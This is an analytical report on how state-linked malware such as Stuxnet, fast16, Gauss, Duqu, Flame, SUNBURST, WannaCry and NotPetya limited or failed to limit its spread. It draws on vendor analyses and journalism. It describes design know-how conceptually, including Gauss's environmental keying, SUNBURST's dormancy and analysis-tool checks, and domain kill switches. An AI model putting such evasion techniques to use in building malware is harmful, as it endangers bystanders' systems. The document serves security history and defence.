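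| 1.101 | Built 14 April 2010 | As in March 2010 | 24 June 2012 | Changes motor speed |

Version 0.5 had a strong limit on spread, whether or not its developers intended it. It travelled only inside Step 7 project files, which people exchange on USB drives or by email, and someone without the Siemens software has little reason to open one. From June 2009 the worm could infect an office computer through an ordinary USB drive. The developers had replaced a method of spreading that suited the target with several that did not, and at some point they also added the 21-day and three-computer rules. McDonald and colleagues conclude that Stuxnet became more aggressive over time.

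The early version could also harm bystanders. It installed a driver that crashed and restarted the computer 20 days after infection. As McDonald and colleagues describe it, the crash happened whether or not the malware found a controller. An office worker would have seen a blue screen and perhaps lost some work.

Version 0.5 also stopped contacting its servers on 11 January 2009, almost six months before it stopped spreading. During that time it could still infect new machines, but the operators could no longer reach those machines directly. A more cautious design would have stopped the spreading before it cut off contact.

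The developers built the next known version twelve days before the old one expired. This suggests that they used expiry dates partly to retire one release as its replacement took over. Securelist infers from the later dates that the attackers expected to have updated the worm by June 2011 and retired or replaced it by June 2012. But the developers could also postpone an expiry date. According to Symantec, one of the few changes in the April 2010 version was a later date for the worm to stop spreading by USB.

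### Did the limits on copying work?

Raymond and colleagues write that Stuxnet was supposed to delete itself from a USB drive after three infections and to delete itself after 21 days, but that these controls were "non-functional". They blame "this error" for the infections in several countries. Symantec, however, describes both controls as part of the working code and gives the three-infection rule as one reason the worm spread slowly from each machine.

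Raymond and colleagues cite only Schneier's essay, which first appeared in Forbes, as evidence that the two USB rules failed. Schneier wrote that the worm was supposed to spread to three additional computers and erase itself after 21 days, "but it doesn't do that", and wondered whether this was a programming mistake or a feature that nobody had switched on. He described no test and showed no code, and he linked to Symantec's analysis only in a postscript. Raymond and colleagues then cite a 2012 New York Times report to explain how the worm infected other countries. The report's sources blamed an error in the code for the escape. That is a separate claim from people with a different kind of knowledge, and it does not show that the USB rules failed.

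Symantec's claim comes from the program itself. Its list of settings includes a time stamp for the start of the infection, with a note that USB infection stops 21 days later. The rule therefore stopped the worm from spreading by USB but left it on the computer, so a worm still there after three weeks was working as its developers had written it.

The two ideas are easy to confuse. Hot Air's *Stuxnet and the shadow war against Iran's nuclear program* (2010) presented the worm's time limit on USB keys as a kind of intended self-destruction. It paraphrased Eric Chien, one of the dossier's three analysts, as explaining that a USB key could not carry the worm for more than 21 days, after which "it disappears". The article appeared in December, two months after Schneier's essay, so it cannot have been his source.

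The code contains the three-infection rule, but evidence that the rule slowed the worm in practice is thin. Symantec reconstructed chains of infection from the records that each copy kept and found that most computers in these chains had infected only one other. It attributed this partly to the rule, but thought the small number of recovered samples probably mattered more.

Schneier's second suggestion, a feature that nobody had switched on, also deserves more attention than it got. One setting let the worm infect drives without checking the time, and another controlled whether it infected a drive or cleaned it. A copy with different settings could have ignored a limit that worked in the copies Symantec analysed. The June 2009 version also used a different method for USB drives. No one has published a test that shows either of these things happening. On the available evidence, Raymond and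 colleagues were wrong about the 21-day rule and had no good basis for calling the other rule broken.

### What code can show about intent

Code is good evidence of what its developers knew. No one writes a check for modules A21 to A28, with 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, without detailed information about a particular plant. It is also good evidence of some of their choices, such as adding the USB rules and later postponing the end of USB spreading.

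The code is much better evidence of what Stuxnet's limits do than of why its developers included them. A rule that removes the worm from a drive after three infections protects bystanders, but it also leaves fewer copies for an antivirus company to find, and the code would look the same whichever purpose the developers had. Symantec observed that all of the worm's ways of spreading worked within local networks. That fits a plan to stay close to the first victims, but it fits equally well with not caring what happened when an engineer took a laptop or a USB drive to another company.

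Guesses based on numbers in the code are even looser. The marker 19790509 can be read as 9 May 1979, the day Iran executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent Jewish businessman, and some commentators took this as a pointer to Israel. Symantec warned against that conclusion because the number might be random and attackers have good reason to implicate someone else. Securelist noticed that Duqu, a related spying tool, contains a number that can stand for 24 June 1982. That date is exactly 30 years before Stuxnet's expiry date, and it is also the day a British Airways jet lost power in all four engines in volcanic ash. Securelist conceded that nobody outside the project could explain the match.

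Even careful code analysis can miss part of a program's history if a version is missing. In 2011 Symantec judged that the S7-417 payload looked unfinished, but said the code might have been active earlier. Two years later McDonald and colleagues showed that the developers had completed this attack first and then moved to another. They inferred from the change that version 0.5 had not fully met the attackers' goals. That is plausible, but the code does not show why the developers dropped the first attack. McDonald and colleagues also know of other versions that nobody has recovered, which may have had different limits.

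## Infection records: how Stuxnet travelled beyond its target

Analysts could reconstruct much of Stuxnet's route because each copy carried a list of the computers it had passed through. Whenever the worm infected a machine, it added the machine's name, Windows domain and IP address to the list, with the date and time. A Windows domain is a group of computers that an organisation manages together, and its name often resembles the organisation's own. If the worm went from computer A to B, then from B to both C and D, the copy on C would list A, B and C, and the copy on D would list A, B and D. Someone with only those two copies could see that the routes split at B.

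By February 2011 Symantec had gathered 3,280 different copies of Stuxnet, many of them from other antivirus firms. The logs in these copies recorded about 12,000 infections across 1,800 domain names. All of them traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The version built in March 2010 accounted for 69 percent of the infections.

Symantec gathered a separate set of records by monitoring, from 20 July 2010, the traffic that infected computers sent to the worm's command-and-control servers. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, using more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. About 60 percent of the computers were in Iran, which leaves roughly 40,000 elsewhere. According to an archived Wikipedia article, Indonesia ranked second early in the outbreak, with 18 percent of infections, and India third, with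 8 percent. The United States had less than 2 percent.

Symantec traced only the 12,000 infections in the logs back to the ten machines. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* wrongly reported that all of the more than 100,000 infections could be traced to them. The others may well have started in the same places, but the recovered copies don't prove it.

### What the records miss

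The server data omits computers that could not reach the servers, such as those behind an air gap, and computers whose owners removed the worm before Symantec began monitoring, about a month after an antivirus firm first reported the worm. On 22 August Symantec noticed that new infections in Iran had stopped appearing in the data, most likely because the country had blocked traffic to the servers. Symantec kept counting new infections elsewhere for another five weeks, so Iran's true share was probably higher than 60 percent.

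The logs are also incomplete, because each copy lists the machines that came before it but not the others those machines infected. A computer appears only if someone recovered a copy from it or from a machine further along the same route, so many computers that didn't pass the worm on must be missing. Symantec had few copies of the June 2009 version and warned that this skewed the comparison with later ones. It also warned that the recorded times depended on the infected computers' clocks and time zones.

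### The five companies

Symantec did not name the five organisations. Three years later Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, did so in *Stuxnet: Zero victims* (2014), after collecting the worm for two years and analysing more than 2,000 copies. It worked mostly by matching the domain names in the logs to Iranian companies, and some matches were better than others:

| Company | Business | First infections | How sure Kaspersky was |
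|---|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic, Isfahan | Automation for steel and power plants | 23 June 2009; 26 April 2010 | Highly certain, after a long search |
| Behpajooh, Isfahan | Industrial automation | 28 June 2009; 23 March and 13 May 2010 | The domain had the company's name |
| Neda Industrial Group | Industrial automation | 7 July 2009 | No doubt |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | 7 July 2009 (19 July according to Symantec) | Practically certain |
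| Kalaye Electric or Kala Naft | Kalaye developed and made Iran's centrifuges | 11 May 2010, on three computers | Two candidates, with Kalaye more likely |

Four of the five companies did work that takes engineers and their laptops into other firms' plants. An attacker who infected those laptops could hope that someone would eventually carry the worm across the air gap at Natanz. The companies were also worth spying on. The worm collected information about the Siemens projects it found, and Foolad Technic probably held the plans of many large Iranian factories.

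How the attackers reached these companies is less clear. Foolad Technic's first infection came about 12 hours after the developers compiled the worm, and Kaspersky thought that was too quick for anyone to have delivered a USB stick. That reasoning depends on the clocks being right on both the developers' computer and the infected one. At the fifth company, Symantec believed someone had plugged the same USB stick into three computers. Two of those infections are logged 17 seconds apart, which leaves little time to move a stick between computers, though the clocks may have disagreed.

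David Sanger, the New York Times reporter whose sources described the American-Israeli operation, suggested another carrier in his 2012 book. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control-system security, summarised Sanger's account as saying that Siemens had set up the plant's control systems and carried the worm in. Siemens is not one of the five companies, but the logs that Symantec studied start in June 2009, so they cannot show who carried the earlier version.

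### From Isfahan to Russia and Belarus

The infection that spread furthest began at Behpajooh on 23 March 2010. The infected computer's IP address changed six days later, so Kaspersky thought it was probably a laptop that joined the company network from time to time. On 24 April the worm moved to a network called MSCCO. Kaspersky believes this belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, whose works are near Isfahan. Mobarakeh had many computers and dealt with dozens of other enterprises, and within two or three months the worm had spread from there to thousands of machines. By July this infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

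Behpajooh's other two infections, in June 2009 and May 2010, hardly spread. The June version had fewer ways to copy itself, but the May version was almost identical to the March one, so the code can't explain much of the difference between those two infections. Kaspersky attributes the wider spread in March to Mobarakeh. Symantec suggested that the March infection may have started in a department with weaker security, or that the recovered copies may not have been representative. The May infection also had only about five weeks to spread before an antivirus firm reported the worm, compared with twelve for the March infection.

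By either company's explanation, how far the worm spread depended heavily on which computer it infected first and who that computer's owner did business with. The developers could not have learned this by testing the code. They limited copying by number of days and number of computers, but not by whether the next computer belonged to anyone connected with Natanz.

Kaspersky's chain explains only part of the spread. It does not explain how the worm became so common in Indonesia, which had far more infections than Russia or Belarus.

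### The account of an escape

Sanger's New York Times report described a different route. According to his sources, an error in a new version let the worm spread to an engineer's computer that was connected to the centrifuges at Natanz. When the engineer later connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant and copied itself around the world.

Sanger's account deserves to be taken seriously because his sources included people who had been in the room when President Obama discussed the leak, and they knew things about the operation's aims that no analyst could get from the code. Sanger also said, in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), that he and his colleagues had first assumed that intelligence officials released the worm on the internet to get it into Natanz, and had later learned that "we had it backward".

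Liam O Murchu of Symantec concluded from the logs that all the infections had begun outside the Natanz plant, contrary to the popular story that Stuxnet escaped from it (Grooten, 2014, *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*). A book by the journalist Kim Zetter also contradicts that story (Goodin, 2014, *Stuxnet Worm Infected High-Profile Targets Before Hitting Iran Nukes*).

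If Stuxnet had spread worldwide from a computer at Natanz, the logs in all the descendant copies would list that computer, including those in copies that analysts recovered in other countries. Iran presumably sent few samples from Natanz to foreign antivirus firms, but that cannot easily explain the plant's absence from the logs. In the chain that Kaspersky followed, the worm went from Behpajooh to the steelmaker's network without passing through Natanz.

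The dates don't fit well either. Sanger reports that the White House meeting took place in the summer of 2010, within days of the escape, but by then the worm had been outside Behpajooh since at least 24 April.

A technical objection is that an engineer could not have caught the worm from the centrifuge controls, because an infected controller held only the payload, without the parts that infect a Windows computer. Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of Siemens's programming tools, made this argument in an interview quoted in *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012). One reader replied that the engineer's computer would probably have shared a network with infected Windows machines and could have caught the worm from them. Constantine answered that engineers disconnect a computer from everything else before attaching it to a controller. Disconnecting it would not have protected it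 from an infected USB stick or project file, so the reader's version remains possible.

Constantine overstated his case when he inferred from the tight clusters in Symantec's logs that Stuxnet was never widespread. Symantec's server data had shown about 100,000 infected computers two years earlier.

An engineer may well have carried a copy out of Natanz, but judging by the logs, such a copy is very unlikely to have caused the worldwide spread. Sanger's sources may have repeated what officials guessed in the first days after the discovery. When the report appeared, however, Langner suspected that one of the sources was shifting the blame for a side effect of the design.

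### Mistake or accepted risk

Even if the worm started with contractors, the attackers may not have expected it to go so far. Symantec called the infections outside the target unintentional side effects of how the worm spread, and thought it had left the first five organisations through their work with partners. Kaspersky blamed "certain errors or design flaws" and concluded that the attackers lost control. The best argument that the wider spread was unintended is that it endangered the secrecy the operation depended on.

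But Kaspersky did not identify an error. At each step in Kaspersky's chain, the worm did what its developers had written it to do. Any flaw was probably in the developers' assumptions about the companies' networks.

In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) argues that the attackers expected the spread and accepted it. He points out that the worm never tried random internet addresses and moved only within networks whose members trusted one another. A contractor from Natanz might also work for a cement plant and infect it, and the plant's other contractors would then carry the worm to their own clients. Some of these firms would have remote links to offices abroad, so the worm could cross continents without attacking anyone over the open internet.

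Langner's main evidence is that infected computers reported their names and addresses to the attackers' servers. From these reports, the attackers could have learned which contractors worked at Natanz, who their other clients were, and perhaps even where secret nuclear sites were. The log inside each copy also fits this explanation, since it would have helped the attackers map the contractors' connections. Including the log would have been odd if they cared only about staying hidden, because antivirus companies could use it to trace the worm back to its first victims.

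The worm's reports to its servers are good evidence that the attackers wanted to track it, but weaker evidence that they foresaw how far it would spread, because they would have needed the same information to see whether it was getting closer to Natanz. Langner also changed his mind about whether they foresaw the spread. In his 2012 response to Sanger, he had called it a "non-anticipated side effect of a design feature", although the reports were already publicly known.

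The developers limited the worm's copying, so they must have expected some unwanted spread. They also made it more infectious in March 2010, after a first version that had not been "viral enough" for their purposes, according to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*. They most likely accepted a greater risk of spread to get better access to Natanz, and badly underestimated how far the worm would spread through the contractors' connections. Nothing in the records shows that they would have accepted 100,000 infections.

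### How the spread exposed the operation

VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. Grooten attributes the discovery to the spread from Behpajooh. Constantine held that wide circulation played no part, because VirusBlokAda found the worm on computers it supported in Iran. Both may be partly right, since the company did not need an infection in Indonesia to find the worm but would probably never have seen a copy that stayed inside Natanz. Langner adds that the later versions were easier to recognise as malware because they used several previously unknown Windows flaws, whereas the earliest looked much like an ordinary Siemens project.

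Defenders then disabled much of what the attackers had built. On 2 August, Microsoft repaired the flaw that let the worm run from a USB drive, and on 14 September it repaired the print-service flaw. The repairs made both flaws less useful for any other operation. The attackers had also lost contact with the infected computers within weeks of the discovery.

After Stuxnet was exposed, Obama asked whether to shut the programme down and decided to continue, according to Sanger's sources. They said that newer versions then disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges. Symantec's samples contain no version built after April 2010. That doesn't disprove their account, since a version that stayed inside the plant might never have reached an antivirus company.

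It is hard to say what the attackers gained from the wider spread. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* (Zetter, 2014) reports that international inspectors saw centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate in January 2010, two months before the most widespread version existed. If Stuxnet caused those failures, an earlier and less infectious version had already reached the plant. But Langner cautions that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 might have had other causes, and nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm infected.

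### Costs and damage elsewhere

Most infections outside Natanz probably did little beyond creating work for the computers' owners. Schneier wrote in 2010 that the worm did nothing to the Windows computers it infected because they were not its real target. It did not sabotage them, but it gave its operators access to any that had an internet connection, so owners had to treat it as a serious intrusion.

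There is no reliable figure for the clean-up costs. Rowe's estimate of $2.9 million in collateral damage is $29 for each of the 100,000 computers that Symantec counted, or about $72 for each one outside Iran. That might pay for about an hour of a technician's time on an office computer, but it looks low for a factory that also had to check its controllers.

Stuxnet also harmed two hardware companies in a way that a perfect target check would not have prevented, because the harm did not come from infection. The attackers signed the worm's drivers with digital certificates stolen from Realtek and JMicron, which both had offices in Taiwan, so that Windows would treat the drivers as legitimate. Verisign, which vouched for the certificates, revoked both in July 2010.

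When Obama learned of the leak, he asked whether the code could do physical damage outside the plant and got hedged answers, according to Sanger's sources. No one has since documented a case of Stuxnet breaking equipment at another site. Some harm may have gone unrecognised, because a factory with a damaged motor might have assumed the motor was faulty, whereas NotPetya's victims could see at once that their computers had stopped working. Such harm was probably uncommon, since the payload needed an unusual combination of equipment to run, and after 2010 anyone with Siemens software could look for the worm's fake file with an ordinary file search.

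Eugene Kaspersky, the founder of Kaspersky Lab, claimed that Stuxnet had also damaged a Russian nuclear power station and the International Space Station, according to Schneier's November 2013 post *More on Stuxnet*. The post reports this in one sentence and gives no details of either case. Kaspersky Lab's own study of the worm's spread, published a year later, describes infections at Russian companies but mentions neither the power station nor the space station. To be damaged, both would also have needed equipment that matched the worm's description of its target. Without better evidence, the claim is not a good reason to think that Stuxnet's limit on effect failed.

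## Code analysis of other state tools: keyed payloads, removal commands and kill switches

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis of the sabotage tool fast16, dates its core parts to 2005, two years before the earliest known release of Stuxnet. The tool checked its target and altered the results of engineering software while the software ran. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judged it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and named Iran as the target. The published evidence for this is circumstantial. For example, fast16 appears with the instruction "carry on" in a leaked list of guidance for US National Security Agency operators who came across other malware. The agency evidently knew of the tool, but an ally could have built it.

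### A check on the calculation itself

fast16 examined program files for a text marker that Intel's compiler leaves behind, then searched them for particular patterns of machine code. Symantec's *Fast16* identified two programs that fit, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes, materials and explosions. When a user opened one of them, fast16 changed the copy in the computer's memory.

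The altered program then checked what the user was simulating. In LS-DYNA, one method of tampering ran only if the user had chosen one of three equations that describe high explosives, certain values had reached five times their starting level, and the density of the simulated material had passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uncompressed uranium has a density of about 19. According to Symantec, it can pass 30 only under the shock of an implosion bomb.

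Above that density, fast16 gradually lowered the calculated stress in the material, aiming for 1 percent of the true value at a density of 60. If the reduction followed a straight line, the program would have reported this share of the true value at a density of 33:

100 − 99 × (33 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = 90.1 percent

The user could have mistaken a 10 percent error for a fault in the model, though Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed that related values no longer agreed. This method would not have altered the results of a car maker's crash simulation on an infected computer, because steel never comes near the required density.

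Another of the three methods looks less selective. It acted whenever an input value was between 30 and 65, and Symantec describes no check for explosives in it. Symantec also says some of the code patterns might occur in other simulation programs. SentinelOne had earlier found matches in PKPM, which engineers use for buildings, and MOHID, which they use for water. fast16 could therefore have corrupted an unrelated project, although nobody has reported a case.

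The tool spread over shared network folders, but only to machines with local addresses, and Symantec concludes that its developers designed it to stay within the target's network. However, the rule checked only whether an address was local, so an infected laptop that joined another company's network would have found local addresses there too. According to SentinelOne, the developers let the tool spread because an engineer who repeated a calculation on a clean computer would have discovered the error.

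fast16 also refused to spread from a machine that had any of 18 security products. SentinelOne calls this a kill switch, but it was a check before installation, and nobody could have used it to stop a copy that was already running.

There is little evidence of what the tool achieved. Its rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software. The developers seem to have added a group for an older build after one for a newer build, and Symantec suggests that the software's users may have gone back to the older build when they saw strange results.

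### A payload that only the target can decrypt

Kaspersky announced Gauss in August 2012. Gauss's developers had encrypted its payload with a key derived from the target machine, a technique called environmental keying, so the malware carried no readable description of its target, unlike Stuxnet and fast16.

Most of Gauss was ordinary spyware. It stole browser passwords and bank logins, and Kaspersky (2012) had recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May, mostly in the Middle East. Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012) notes that it used the same command-and-control infrastructure as Flame. But Gauss also put files on USB sticks, and these files contained an encrypted payload. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* sets out what they did on each computer:

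1. The code listed the folders in the computer's "Path" setting, which tells Windows where to look for programs. It added the names of installed program folders, but only those that began with a character beyond "z" in the computer's character set, such as a tilde or an Arabic or Hebrew letter.
2. It combined the entries into every possible pair and added a fixed string, called a salt, to each pair.
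3. It ran each result through a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The calculation is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The code then hashed the output another 10,000 times.
4. It compared the final number with one stored in the code. If no pair produced a match, it stopped.
5. If a pair matched, the code hashed that pair again with a second salt and derived a key from the result. It used this key to decrypt the first of three sections, then changed the input slightly to get a new key for each of the other two.
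6. It checked each decrypted section for an expected value and, if all was well, ran the payload.

The code therefore contains the salts and the stored number, but neither the folder names nor the key. The second salt prevents anyone from working out the key from the stored number. An analyst can remove the target check from Stuxnet and then read or run the sabotage code, whereas removing the check from Gauss would leave the payload encrypted.

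Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of folder names without success and asked the public for help. No one is known to have published a decryption since. The repeated hashing slows down guessing, but the main obstacle is that nobody knows which names to try. Suppose analysts had a million candidates for each of the two names and a computer that could calculate ten billion hashes a second. Trying every pair would take:

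10⁶ × 10⁶ × 10⁴ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

They would succeed only if both names were on their lists. If one name were eight unknown letters from the 28-letter Arabic alphabet, it would have 28⁸ (about 378 billion) possible values, and the search would take around 12,000 years.

A wrong pair of names has a negligible chance of producing the right number, but any computer with the right pair would unlock the payload. If the folder belonged to a commercial program with a standard installation, many of its customers' computers might match.

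Keying protected bystanders only from the payload. The files on the USB stick still collected information about every computer they ran on and saved it to the stick, whether or not the computer matched. Quarkslab's *A Brief History of Armored Malware and Malicious Crypto* compares Gauss with Bradley, a design that the French researcher Eric Filiol described. Bradley's code for infecting other machines is encrypted too, and each decrypted layer calculates the key to the next. A copy on the wrong machine should therefore be unable to spread or run its payload. Gauss apparently had no such layers and decrypted all its sections together.

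Kaspersky pointed out that the encrypted block was big enough to hold code like Stuxnet's for attacking industrial controllers. Its size is weak evidence of sabotage, since a spying module could be just as large.

### Removal by default and removal on command

Duqu shared much of Stuxnet's code but was built for spying. CrySyS, a university laboratory in Budapest, brought it to Symantec's attention in October 2011. Duqu didn't copy itself. Symantec found that the operators chose each further computer and infected it using passwords they had captured with a keylogger. Symantec confirmed infections in eight countries, at what it believed were six organisations.

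The developers also put time limits on Duqu. In the sample Symantec recovered, the installer worked only during an eight-day window. Once installed, Duqu deleted itself after a stored number of days. Symantec's *W32.Duqu*, an early summary, gave the number as 36, but the full report later gave 30 as the default.

The operators could extend this. On 18 October 2011 Symantec saw Duqu download a small module, compiled the day before, to change the stored number of days. Duqu could also relay instructions to computers without an internet connection through the machine that had infected them.

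Duqu stayed on a computer only as long as its operators kept renewing it. If they lost their servers, every infection would eventually delete itself, which Symantec thought was meant to prevent discovery. This also protects bystanders, because an infection ends even if the operators forget about it or can't reach it. Stuxnet's 21-day rule, by contrast, left the worm on the computer. Symantec's account of Duqu's removal is based on the code and gives no count of the computers from which Duqu actually deleted itself.

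Flame, by contrast, stayed on a computer until its operators sent a command to remove it. In early June 2012, days after the malware became public, Symantec saw a Flame server send this command to some honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers leave open to infection. According to The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012), the server then supplied a module containing a list of Flame's files and folders, which the module deleted and overwrote with random characters.

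The operators created the latest version of the removal module on 9 May, according to IT World Canada. ITPro's *Symantec puts Flame virus on suicide watch* places that about three weeks before the news broke. Flame already had a built-in removal component named SUICIDE, and Symantec did not know why the operators sent a new one instead.

The module reached only infected computers that contacted a server the operators still controlled. Security firms had by then taken over some of the other servers, according to Infopackets' *Flame Hackers Kill Own Malware with Suicide Module*. A computer that reported only to those servers, or had no connection, would have kept its copy of Flame. The honeypots are good evidence of what the command did, but they can't show how many victims received it.

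Flame's operators had to remove it from infected machines just as defenders were cutting off their ability to do so. Operators who want to keep that ability have to use it early or, like Duqu's, make removal the default. Removal rid Flame's victims of the malware, but it was not designed for their benefit, and it also destroyed evidence they could have used to find out what Flame had taken.

### Infecting widely and choosing afterwards

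Duqu's operators picked their victims in advance, but the operators of SUNBURST, a backdoor discovered in December 2020, infected thousands of organisations and then picked targets from among them. They hid the backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program, and sent those updates out between March and June 2020. SecurityWeek reports that the United States and others have attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

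FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains how the backdoor worked. It lay dormant for about two weeks and did not proceed while certain analysis tools were running. It then looked up a name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses. The name began with a string that encoded the victim's network name and ended in a domain the operators controlled, so they could tell from the lookup alone which organisation it came from.

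If their reply contained an address in one of about a dozen ranges, SUNBURST shut down and changed a setting so that it would not run again. If the reply pointed to a second domain, SUNBURST connected there and began taking commands, such as instructions to copy files or start programs. Sandin and Ware, of the network-security company Infoblox, describe three modes: passive while the backdoor only sent DNS requests, active once it had received the second domain, and disabled. FireEye thought the operators probably used these replies to select their targets.

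Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of Orion, but SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them, or less than 0.6 percent. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low figure, but The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports that the company based it partly on DNS records. Those records are good evidence because a DNS reply activated the backdoor. SolarWinds also described the figure as consistent with US government estimates. The 18,000 figure counts downloads, and SolarWinds says that some of those customers could not have been affected.

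The operators chose to hold back, but they could activate a copy of the malware at any time until they disabled it or the victim removed it. Thousands of organisations they never entered still had to check their networks for intruders. Being selective also helped the operators stay hidden, because each extra break-in risked discovery.

### Kill switches that outsiders triggered

SUNBURST shut down if its operators' domain resolved to an address in certain ranges, which gave defenders a kill switch. In December 2020 FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to use it, according to a statement FireEye gave to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). Duo reported that the domain then began to resolve to an address owned by Microsoft. iTnews' *FireEye, GoDaddy and Microsoft flick SolarWinds SUNBURST 'killswitch'* points out that one of the ranges in the code belongs to Microsoft. An administrator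 could presumably have done the same for a single network by setting its name server to return a local address for the domain, because the ranges also included local addresses.

The switch worked only on copies that were still contacting the domain, and it came nine months after the first malicious updates. A FireEye spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that in the intrusions the company had seen, the attackers had moved quickly to set up other ways into the network. Disabling SUNBURST did not close those, so the switch was most useful to organisations the attackers had never entered.

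WannaCry had a switch that was even easier to trigger. The worm spread around the world on 12 May 2017, encrypting victims' files and demanding a ransom. It used the same leaked EternalBlue attack tool as NotPetya did six weeks later. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. Each copy of the worm first tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name and exited if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the name until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found it in the code that afternoon and bought it for about ten dollars. He hoped to track infections, and discovered that he had stopped most of the outbreak.

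Registering the domain couldn't restore files that the worm had already encrypted. It also didn't protect computers that couldn't reach the domain, such as those on company networks that allowed web access only through a proxy server, which the worm's check did not use. Within days, researchers found altered versions of the worm that used a different domain or had no check at all.

It is still unclear whether WannaCry's developers meant the check as a kill switch. Hutchins thought it was a clumsy way to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a simulated network that answers every request, so an answer from a domain that does not exist would reveal the simulation. But the developers used one fixed name, and once someone registered it, the check gave the same result on every connected computer as it would in a simulation. Others thought the check was a deliberate emergency stop. An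 unregistered name fits both explanations, since the domain for an emergency stop has to stay unregistered until someone wants to use it. The developers left it unregistered for hours while the worm spread out of control, which slightly favours Hutchins's view, although they may have been content to let it run.

In both cases, anyone who controlled a domain name could stop the malware, and the code could not check who was answering. Developers could prevent this by having the tool accept only stop commands with a valid digital signature. Outsiders could not then stop it if the operators refused to or had lost contact with it.

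### The tools nobody has found

Stuxnet's target check was more typical of state malware than the way it spread. fast16 had a comparable fingerprint, and Gauss had a target check that was harder to defeat. But Duqu, Flame and SUNBURST could receive instructions from their operators, and the operators of Duqu and SUNBURST selected individual victims. The air gap at Natanz made it much harder for Stuxnet's operators to send instructions or select individual victims.

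This comparison covers only tools that someone discovered, and some of the limits were meant to prevent discovery. Researchers might never find a tool that stayed in one building and deleted itself on time, so tools whose limits on spread failed are probably overrepresented here. Harm to unintended targets can also go unnoticed. A copy of fast16 sat on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, for nearly ten years, and only one antivirus engine flagged it. If fast16 had corrupted the wrong company's calculations, the engineers there would probably have blamed their software.

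| Tool | Limit | Who could trigger it | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | Acts only on certain simulations; copies itself only to local addresses | Nobody; the code decided | Analysts found the checks in the code, but there are no public records of infections or damage |
| Gauss | Payload encrypted with a key based on the target's folder names | Nobody; only a matching machine could unlock it | More than 2,500 infections; no known public decryption |
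| Duqu | Deletes itself after 30 days by default | The code, unless the operators extended the period | Operators sent a module to extend it; number of removals unknown |
| Flame | Removal module | Operators, through servers they still controlled | Symantec's honeypots received it; number of victims cleaned unknown |
| SUNBURST | Stays passive until the operators select the victim | Operators | Up to 18,000 downloads; fewer than 100 customers hacked, by SolarWinds' estimate |
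| SUNBURST | Shuts down if a DNS reply falls in certain ranges | Anyone who controlled the reply | Defenders disabled copies still contacting the domain, but intruders kept other access |
| WannaCry | Exits if a certain domain answers | Anyone who registered the domain | Most of the outbreak stopped; encrypted files stayed encrypted |

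## Damage records: how NotPetya reached companies around the world

NotPetya spread beyond its target much as Stuxnet had, through private networks between organisations. But it was built to wreck every Windows computer it ran on, so its victims noticed quickly and some later disclosed their losses. Investigators have traced its route from a Ukrainian tax program to container ports and an American hospital group.

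### The attack of 27 June 2017

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that companies use to send tax information to the Ukrainian government. About 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used it, according to *The MeDoc Connection*, an account by Cisco Talos researchers who worked on the maker's servers after the attack. Multinationals with offices in Ukraine also used the program.

The attackers broke into the systems of M.E.Doc's maker and hid a backdoor in some of the program's updates. *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak antivirus company ESET, identifies three of these updates, from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. A computer that installed the last one began checking M.E.Doc's update server for commands every two minutes, but for five days it received nothing destructive. On 27 June the attackers logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen password and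 redirected its traffic to a machine they controlled in France, which sent out NotPetya.

From each computer it infected, NotPetya looked for others on the same network. It collected passwords from the computer's memory and used them to copy itself to other machines with ordinary Windows administration tools. Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, found that it used two leaked attack tools, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, only if those steps failed.

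NotPetya then encrypted the computer's files and scheduled a restart. After the restart, a fake disk-check screen hid further encryption, and then a demand for $300 in bitcoin appeared. ESET's *TeleBots are back* (2017) explains that the attackers could not have supplied a working key to victims who paid. Victims had paid only about $10,000 by 4 July, according to Minárik, who thinks the ransom was most likely a cover for economic sabotage.

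### What the leaked tool contributed

EternalBlue, leaked by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, exploits a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) notes that the company had fixed the flaw on 14 March 2017, 15 weeks before NotPetya. WannaCry had also publicly shown in May what the tool could do.

The EternalBlue patch did not protect against copies of NotPetya that used a valid administrator password. Because NotPetya used EternalBlue only as a fallback, the exploit's leak may have mattered less than its fame suggests. Nobody has published how many machines each method infected.

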